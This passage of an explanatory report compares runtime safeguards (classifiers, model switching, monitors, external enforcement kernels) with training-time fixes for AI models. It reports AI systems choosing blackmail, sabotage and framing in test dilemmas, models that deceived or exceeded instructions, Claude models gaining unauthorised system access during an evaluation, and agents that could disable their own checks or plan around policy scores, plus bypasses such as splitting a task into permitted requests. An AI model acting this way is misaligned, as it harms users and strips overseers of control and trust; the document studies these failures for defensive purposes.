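Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but calls the hidden version a serious mistake. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also defends the company's right to use visible filters and describes the hidden safeguard as the damaging part. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's rule, in which the lab with the best model would agree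 not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else kept access. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his post.

The case for visibility seems stronger, at least for a limit that depends on an uncertain guess about what a user is doing. But by Anthropic's own reasoning, a visible classifier needs broader coverage and so flags more harmless requests. The company gave no new estimate in its announcement to replace the 0.03%.

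### A reported bypass

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

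Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic believed the technique had entered the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities behind it. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

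The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

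Some users thought the model had become less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal technology blog, paddo (2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This kind of change could mislead a drift monitor. Suppose Fable solves 80% of a company's coding tasks and Opus solves 60%. If the classifier starts diverting an extra 10% of the tasks, the success rate drops by two percentage points, although neither the models nor the tasks have changed. A company that builds on such a service should record which model gave each answer and compare each model's results separately.

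### Later changes to the classifiers

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The classifier follows written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback, now the newer Opus 5.

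Anthropic attributes the drop in fallbacks to a classifier that better separates harmless from dual-use requests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but the classifier would then have missed more of the requests it is meant to catch. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, its cybersecurity filter works in two stages:

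1. An activation probe screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A language model trained as a classifier examines that traffic and decides, together with the probe's verdict, whether to block the conversation.

The design resembles the combination that Google DeepMind's researchers tested. The second stage can't catch harmful requests that the first stage misses. If the probe forwards 95% of harmful requests to the classifier and the classifier catches 98% of those, the system catches about 93% of all harmful requests.

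Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, but it reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. One reason is that the rules now allow Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. The filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique.

The safeguards also measurably reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1. The two models have the same weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a gap of 0.7 points for the next version, but on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the filters improved.

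### What the companies' figures leave out

OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT's routing give neither the share of messages switched nor a false-alarm rate. Anthropic has published more numbers, but they also leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge the filters.

The launch figure is a percentage of sessions, not requests. If a session contains 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 4.9% of sessions will include one. The average also doesn't show how fallbacks are distributed among users. If 5% of users had a fallback in 80% of their sessions and everyone else had one in 1%, the overall rate would again be just under 5%, assuming everyone had the same number of sessions. A biologist or a security engineer could find the service nearly unusable despite the low average.

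The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is also missing. In the safety margin example, the lower threshold diverted 593 of 10,000 requests. If 10 of the 10,000 had been harmful instead of 100, the same classifier would have diverted about 509. The fallback rate would hardly change, but only 2% of the diverted requests would be harmful instead of 17%.

The 85% cut in biology fallbacks also doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through. Suppose the old classifier diverted 980 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones, and the new one diverts 150 in total. An operator who only counts fallbacks can't tell whether those 150 include all 20 harmful requests or only ten.

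The new cybersecurity classifier's figure of over 99% applies to one technique. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent, and Anthropic says the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

To estimate missed cases, Anthropic needs examples it already knows are harmful. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of those in Anthropic's own test set, but an attacker may try something the set doesn't contain. For a separate test on searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. If a probe misses a type of request, that type may never enter the sample, and the test would not reveal the miss. The grades are also a model's judgements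 rather than ground-truth labels.

The testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to break its safeguards. It didn't produce a complete working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic judged one of these to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into smaller requests that the rules allow individually. A filter that judges each request separately is poorly suited to stopping this. Anthropic keeps traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

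### Practice in late 2026

The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still one model with different safeguards. In most of Anthropic's applications, the fallback now depends on both the topic and the model in use:

| Model in use | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request |
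|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch to another model |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes some requests about frontier AI development to Opus 5. Cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8 because Anthropic also restricts Opus 5 in that field. Opus 5.5 blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning without switching to another model.

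When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, Claude switches the conversation to Opus and stays there until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. ChatGPT's router in 2025 instead returned to the original model after one message. Claude shows a notice when it switches and labels the answer with the model that gave it. If the user switches back while the flagged request is still in the conversation, the classifier may fire again. The user can avoid this by editing the earlier message, or can turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

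The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text on a web page can therefore trigger a fallback when a user asks for a summary of the page. The help page also says that false positives are rarest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, but doesn't give the rates.

Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, the API responds to a blocked request with the usual success code and a separate field that gives the reason for stopping. A program that checks only the success code could mistake this response for a finished answer.

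## Runtime safeguards compared with changes in training

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic's classifiers restrict the use of the model's dangerous abilities without removing them. A developer can also try to train a fault out of a model. Researchers have to try both remedies on the same fault to learn which works better.

### Steering at runtime and during training

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data that made them more malicious, more flattering or more likely to make things up. A *persona vector* v is the direction in a model's activations that separates replies with one of these traits from replies without it, much like the Assistant Axis.

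The runtime remedy subtracts a multiple of this vector from the activations h of the finished model:

h ← h − αv.

The training remedy adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards:

h ← h + αv.

Steering a model toward a bad trait during training can prevent it from learning that trait. Suppose the new data would move the model's average position along v from 0 to 3. If steering already adds those 3 units, the model can fit the data without changing its weights in that direction. When the steering stops, its average position returns to near 0.

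Steering at runtime and steering during fine-tuning both reduced the traits. Runtime steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while steering during fine-tuning preserved them better. One likely reason is that constant runtime steering shifts every reply, including those that never had the trait. Activation capping corrects only some replies and did not measurably reduce ability, so the loss may be avoidable.

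The training remedy had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers could steer the model while it was learning the fault. An operator who discovers the fault after deployment would have to repeat the fine-tuning and might not have the data.

### Editing the weights after fine-tuning

A developer can also change the weights of a finished model without retraining it. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that gave more unsafe answers after developers adapted them to a specialized field. It fine-tunes a safe model with the same architecture on harmful data until that model becomes unsafe, then uses the change in weights to calculate a *safety vector*. It scales this vector to limit interference with the adapted model's skills and adds it to the adapted model's weights.

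The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to harmful test questions, and how well it did in its own field.

| Adapted model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, coding | 80% | 3% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | 8% | 0.2% | 74% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, coding | 32% | 5% | 68% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B, tested on coding | 65% | 15% | 41% | 44% |

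The medical result comes from a version that edits different layers from the other three. Wu and colleagues also compared EnchTable with two runtime methods and reported fewer unsafe answers and higher task scores with EnchTable. They designed EnchTable, so a comparison by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

Weight changes can also ruin a model. Three rival editing methods left the Qwen model unable to solve any of the coding problems and raised its share of unsafe answers to between 55% and 76%. A developer would notice damage this severe in pre-release tests. A runtime correction can also cause damage, but that damage may depend on live conditions that no earlier test included.

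EnchTable also left some unsafe answers for a filter to catch. The adapted coding and mathematics models gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of jailbreaks that misrepresent the purpose of a request before the repair, and to 25% to 45% after it.

### How far training carries over

Training data can't cover every situation a model will meet, so a training-time fix has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this with fictional dilemmas. In each one, a model working as an agent could reach its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average, and the researchers then gave it further training of different kinds:

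| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. The advice data resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. They still worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, while using one twenty-eighth as much text.

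The benefit of this training depended on the quality of the advice. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the model made unethical choices in 19% of cases, almost as often as without any extra training.

They also ran a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the test brought no improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

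In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about training. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. In the dilemma experiments, the most obvious remedy also generalised poorly, and the researchers found a better one by trying many data sets and checking the results on tests unlike the training data. It seems possible for training to generalise well, but developers can't assume that it will.

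After reporting progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't try.

In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The safety training seems tied to a particular character, so it may be less effective when a conversation moves the model away from that character. A monitor based on the Assistant Axis could complement the training by warning the operator when this happens.

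### The case for runtime layers

After concept drift, the lender can't retrain its model until new loans mature. Until then, a runtime safeguard is the only remedy, even if imperfect. A monitor can also show when to retrain, as in the Toronto hospital study.

Many operators also have no access to the weights. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for companies that rent a model through an API. A second model reads each request, refuses the clearly harmful ones, and attaches a short risk report to the rest, which the main model receives before it answers. For example, a request for "a chemistry lesson in the form of a story" might arrive with a note that the story would have to include a working recipe.

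Xu and colleagues tested this safeguard on four models and five families of jailbreaks, and it reduced successful attacks. The main difficulties are delay, disguised intentions and long prompts that dilute the warning signs. A quick version of the safeguard processes the request once, and a slower one analyzes it in several steps.

Runtime layers are also quicker to update. Xu and colleagues argue that training is expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new jailbreaks. When Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier without changing the main model. But this fix was narrow, because the abilities the safeguards were meant to block remained in the model's weights.

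A separate safeguard is also easier to inspect than a weight change. An operator can replay last month's traffic through a new filter, count the requests it would divert and read a sample of them. A weight change can affect any reply on any subject, so no single sample shows everything it changed. A neural classifier may be as hard to explain as the main model, but it has a single job that the operator can measure. The operator still needs labels to tell whether the diverted requests were harmful, and has to check the undiverted ones for harmful requests that the filter missed.

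### Enforcement outside the agent

An agent that can run code may be able to interfere with its own safeguards. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) points out that many guardrails run inside the same program as the agent. The agent could replace a checking function with one that approves everything, or use a tool that the check doesn't cover.

They therefore describe enforcement from outside as a layer of its own, called *execution-time alignment*. It complements training as well as the prompts and filters that act while a model produces its answer. They require four properties:

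1. The control runs in a separate process that the agent can't change.
2. Every consequential action has to go through the control, because the operator leaves no other route.
3. If the control fails or is unreachable, the action doesn't happen. The agent also can't start without it.
4. Every approval leaves a signed record that outsiders can check. The control doesn't hold the operator's signing key, so an attacker who takes over the control can't forge a complete record.

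For example, the lender could let an agent prepare loans but route every payment through such a control, which would block any loan above £50,000 without an underwriter's approval. The limit would hold however badly the agent behaved. But the control couldn't measure the risk of default on a permitted loan of £20,000, so it would do nothing about drift in the credit model.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested their kernel on an AI system that modifies its own code. An adversarial program attempted 1,000 modifications, 704 of them to the safety-critical core, and the kernel refused all 704. If these attempts were independent and similar to a real attacker's, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. An automated proof also checked that the kernel's decision function refuses when something goes wrong. The proof is stronger evidence than the test for this one property, but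 it doesn't show that the operator has written the right rules.

Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which developed both the kernel and the system it controlled. They also state that the kernel checks actions, not text, so it can't stop an agent from flattering a user or giving bad advice. It can't prevent an operator from approving a harmful policy either.

Like the Simplex architecture, the kernel uses a small, verified component to limit a large, unverified one. Its fallback is to refuse, which is safe for a payment but might not be safe for an agent controlling a machine.

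### The case against relying on them

A monitor can react only to what it measures. Pure concept drift doesn't change any of the lender's label-free signals, and language models pose a related problem when they don't write down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

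Monitors that read a model's activations may compensate for this, and Anthropic already uses some in production. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

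Developers can train only against failures they have found or imagined. But a runtime monitor checks live cases, including kinds that nobody expected, and it may flag a case as unusual even if no one can yet explain what is wrong with it.

A switching rule also needs a sound fallback. Suppose drift raises the loan model's error rate to 20%, and the old scorecard's error rate is 18% in the same downturn. Even with a perfect monitor, switching every application to the scorecard would prevent only two errors per 100. Human review might do better, but a lender with enough underwriters to review every application would have little need for the model. A chat service has an easier choice because it can often refuse a request or send it to a weaker model with little harm to the user.

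Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the provider's runtime safeguards, such as filters, capping and switching rules. Changes made in training are part of the weights, so they are the only protection the provider can include for these users. Later fine-tuning may weaken that protection, however. Wu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct fine-tuned on coding examples and found that it gave unsafe answers 27% of the time, compared with about 3% for the original.

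Providers also run models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in the test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better training might have prevented these incidents, but better filters for the public service would not have, because the evaluation didn't use them.

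### When two layers miss the same failures

The replies on both sides suggest using training and runtime safeguards together. How much the combination helps depends on whether the monitor catches the failures that remain after training:

failures that get through = failure rate × share of those failures that the monitor misses.

Suppose a trained model produces 20 harmful replies per 1,000, and its monitor caught 90% of harmful replies in tests. If the monitor also catches 90% of this model's harmful replies, 2 per 1,000 get through. If it catches only half of them, 10 per 1,000 get through.

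Such a difference can arise even if the monitor was tested fairly. Before the training, the model produced 10 harmful replies per 100, 8 blatant and 2 subtle. The monitor caught all 8 blatant replies and 1 subtle one, so its detection rate was 90%. The training then removed only the blatant replies.

| Safeguards | Harmful replies per 100 | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
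| Monitor only | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Training only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both, if the monitor still caught 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Both, with only subtle failures left | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, training reduces fallbacks but doesn't reduce the harm that reaches users, because the monitor already caught everything the training removed. If training had removed the subtle failures instead, the monitor would have caught the rest and no harmful replies would have reached users. To get the most benefit from both layers, a developer should therefore direct training at the failures the monitor tends to miss.

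Training the model on cases that set off the monitor's alarm would concentrate on failures the monitor already catches, and the model might learn to avoid the alarm while still having the fault. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on dilemmas close to their test.

Monitors can also share a model's weaknesses when both come from the same developer. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often use their own internal models to monitor the AI agents they run in-house. If a model doesn't recognise that hiding a code change is wrong, a monitor built from the same model may not recognise it either. A monitor from another developer, a probe that reads activations or a fixed rule about permitted actions would be less likely to make the same mistake. Models from different developers may still share errors if they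 learned from similar data.

To measure the overlap, an operator needs examples of the model's own failures. If 2 in 100 replies are failures, the operator would have to check about 5,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100 failures. If the monitor had caught 50 of them, its true detection rate would probably be between 40% and 60%, well below the advertised 90%. Checking only the replies that triggered an alarm would take less work but would not reveal any failures the monitor missed. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test whether the companies' monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue.

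Better training also makes a monitor's alarms less reliable. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. Before training, it raised 9 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones per 100 replies, so 91% of its alarms were correct. After training, with only subtle failures left, it raises 1 correct alarm and 0.98 false ones, so only about half are correct. The system now makes about ten times as many needless fallbacks for each harmful reply it stops. A runtime layer can also help less when the model already behaves well. For example, Gubernaut made little difference to GPT-5.5, which was already calm.

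### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

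Anthropic had released Fable 5 behind classifiers three months earlier, but the two companies were dealing with different problems. Fable's main risk was that users would ask for help with dangerous work in a few fields, and a classifier can detect requests in those fields. Deception can occur in any task, even when the user's request is harmless, so a monitor would have to detect it in the model's replies, actions or activations.

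An external control could partly address the other fault by requiring approval before an agent deletes files or sends a payment, even if the agent wouldn't have asked. It would be less useful when the agent does more than the user wanted using only permitted actions, for example, by rewriting a whole program when asked to fix one function.

Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Employees may use a model before the public filters are in place, which gives a developer another reason to fix behaviour in training. OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model over its behaviour doesn't show that runtime safeguards would have failed to contain it.

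## Reports of switching that failed or was exploited

Switching to a fallback can itself cause harm. Examples from AI and control engineering include chattering, judge drift and the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Some of the best-documented cases involve road vehicles, because accidents and fraud lead to official investigations. In those cases, the harm came less from a missed alarm than from how the system responded to the situation it inferred.

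### Cruise's harmful pullover

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her and ran over her. After a very brief stop, it moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the accident in a technical report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The table combines timings from that report and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

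| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

After a collision, the software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on where on the car the impact had occurred, which the software inferred from tracking data recorded just before the impact. At that point, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software located her beside the car when she was in front of it, and selected the pullover.

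A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the wrong diagnosis. Exponent found no failed sensor or computer, so a component health check would not have detected a problem.

Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that updated collision software would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered 950 copies of the driverless software. When a switching rule misjudges a collision, every car running that rule can repeat the mistake.

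The car was programmed to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the stop with the lowest risk. Pulling over is a good fallback if a sensor fails on an open road, but not if someone is under the car. As with the Simplex architecture, the fallback is safe only from some starting states, and the software had misidentified the car's state.

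One of the two possible mistakes was also far more harmful than the other. Suppose that blocking a lane until remote staff have checked the cameras does 1 unit of harm, and driving with a person under the car does 10,000. Pulling over immediately is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 10,000. A rule that picks the response for the most likely type of collision ignores this difference in harm.

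Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the remote staff. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Exponent similarly concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating, although such a driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

All three accounts rely on Cruise's own data, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports show the company as favourably as possible. The relevant finding is unfavourable to Cruise, which makes it more credible.

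### GPT-5's broken switcher

After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT's broken router had made the model seem weaker. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that developers complained about its performance. OpenAI said it had fixed the routing, and it restored access to the older GPT-4o for some users.

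An outage like this can lower quality even though every model still works. Suppose that 30% of questions are hard. The fast model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and the reasoning model correctly answers 80% of hard ones. If the router sends the easy questions to the fast model and the hard ones to the reasoning model, 87% of answers are correct. If the router breaks and the fast model answers everything, 75% are correct.

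Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, but the operator could immediately see, without any labels, that the share of questions reaching the reasoning model had fallen from 30% to zero. The operator could also send the router a known hard question every few minutes and check which model answers it.

The outage probably doesn't explain all of the disappointment. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that the main problem was that GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4. Goldman doesn't report what share of messages the outage affected or how much quality fell, so it's hard to tell how much each problem contributed.

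### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen deceived emissions testers with software that recognised an official test and switched how the engine ran. The software used fixed rules to recognise the test and involved no machine learning.

Regulators usually test a car on rollers that let its wheels turn while it stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile, so any laboratory can repeat the test. The US city test, for example, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that publishing the exact conditions makes the test fair but also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise it.

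Volkswagen's software used measurements such as time and distance travelled to decide whether a car was being tested. The software ran the full emissions controls only during tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen wanted to avoid the controls' drawbacks. According to a legal complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load instead of the required 120,000.

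Volkswagen later made the switch more precise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes hardware failures that appeared around 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and entered test mode only after recognising a test. They also added steering wheel angle as a signal, since a car tested on rollers is not steered. Volkswagen installed the change through software updates and told customers and regulators that it would improve durability and emissions.

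Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road. After they published their results in March 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators misleading explanations for more than 18 months. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software.

Contag and colleagues instead searched the code of 926 versions of engine software and found a potential test-detecting switch in 406 of them (44%). The share of cars with such a switch could be different, because a single version can run in many cars. They also found a timer-based switch in the Fiat 500X, and strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code for both manufacturers.

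A lender could face a milder version of this problem. If it tests its model every quarter on the same 500 old applications and the model's supplier knows this, the supplier can tune the model to do well on those 500. The lender then learns little from the test about how the model treats new applicants.

### Strategic classification

People can also adapt to a rule that they didn't write. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the standard mathematical account of this in *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper. The lender first publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to accepted applicants and 0 to the rest. An applicant whose true details are x then presents the details y that maximise

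f(y) − c(x, y),

where c is the cost of changing x into y, measured as a share of what acceptance is worth.

Suppose a loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant and each extra point on the credit score costs £100 to fake, so faking up to 10 points is worthwhile. A pass mark of 50 admits anyone willing to cheat who has a true score of 40 or more. Raising the mark to 60 means cheats need a true score of 50 again, but it also rejects honest people with scores between 50 and 59.

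For example, take 1,000 applicants with scores spread evenly from 0 to 99, of whom 80% will cheat if it gets them a loan:

| Pass mark | Applicants who cheat | Accepted with a true score below 50 | Rejected with a true score of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80% of those who would gain | 80 | 0 |
| 60 | 80% of those who would gain | 0 | 20 |

This kind of cheating is drift that the rule itself causes. A given score now means a higher risk than before, so the lender has concept drift as well as a change in its inputs. In the second row, 80 people move from the 40–49 band to the 50–59 band. With four bands (below 40, 40–49, 50–59 and 60 or above), the PSI is only 0.18, below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. A chart of scores would still show an unusual cluster just above the pass mark.

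Hardt and colleagues proved that, for one broad family of costs, a lender can efficiently learn a rule that does nearly as well as the best possible one. But the lender has to know those costs, and later researchers questioned whether the lender's accuracy should be the only aim. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that making the rule more robust to cheating also makes it harder for qualified people to pass, and that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. In the loan example, an applicant who pays £200 per point can add only 5 points, and so needs a true score of at least 55 to reach a pass mark of 60. Someone who pays £100 per point needs only 50.

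Another reply is that some changes are honest. An applicant who pays off a debt to raise a score may really have become a safer borrower. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied how a rule can reward this kind of effort. The lender could give more weight to outstanding debts, which are hard to change without real improvement, and less to a self-reported job title.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) showed that keeping the rule secret instead can make a classifier less accurate, because applicants respond to a mistaken idea of the rule. Hidden switching also harms honest users, as the reaction to Fable 5's invisible limits showed.

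### The stated limits of Policies on Paths

An AI agent might adapt to a rule the way a loan applicant does. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, March 2026) describes a framework called "Policies on Paths", which checks each proposed action in light of the agent's earlier steps. For example, sending an email might be harmless on its own but a violation if the agent has just read confidential records.

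Each policy j gives the proposed action a probability π_j of breaking that policy. The system combines them into

v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j),

which is the chance of breaking at least one policy if the risks are independent. With two policies at 10% and 20%, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Depending on v, the system lets the action proceed, pauses to give the agent guidance or ask for human approval, or blocks the action and ends the task.

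Kaptein and colleagues stated that the framework assumes agents don't model the rules and plan around them. They considered this reasonable for the agents of the time but called it "a fragile assumption". An agent with long-term memory, access to its own scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. Some AI services already store memories between conversations.

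Even without any planning, small risks can add up. A system that blocks actions only when v exceeds 30% would allow ten steps with a 5% risk each. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 40%. One proposed remedy is to simulate the agent's likely next steps and score them before allowing the current one. Kaptein and colleagues leave open whether this can be made reliable.

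Adding more policies causes the opposite problem. If 20 policies each give a harmless action a 2% risk, v is 33% and the system blocks the action. The size of these errors depends on whether actions scored at 2% really are violations one time in 50. To check this, an operator needs records of past tasks in which someone has judged whether each action was a violation. Kaptein and colleagues say that too few of these labelled records exist, and call this the central open problem.

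The paper presents no experiments. Its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the researchers work. The scores are meant to measure severity and are not calibrated probabilities. The framework is therefore better evidence of which checks an operator needs than of how well those checks work.

### Independent signals

A second signal is most useful if it doesn't depend on the same data as the first. In the Cruise accident, the tracking data were wrong, but the wheels were turning at different rates because of the person under the car. The car detected this mismatch and stopped after about 20 feet. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel check had a different purpose, but it worked because it didn't rely on the lidar.

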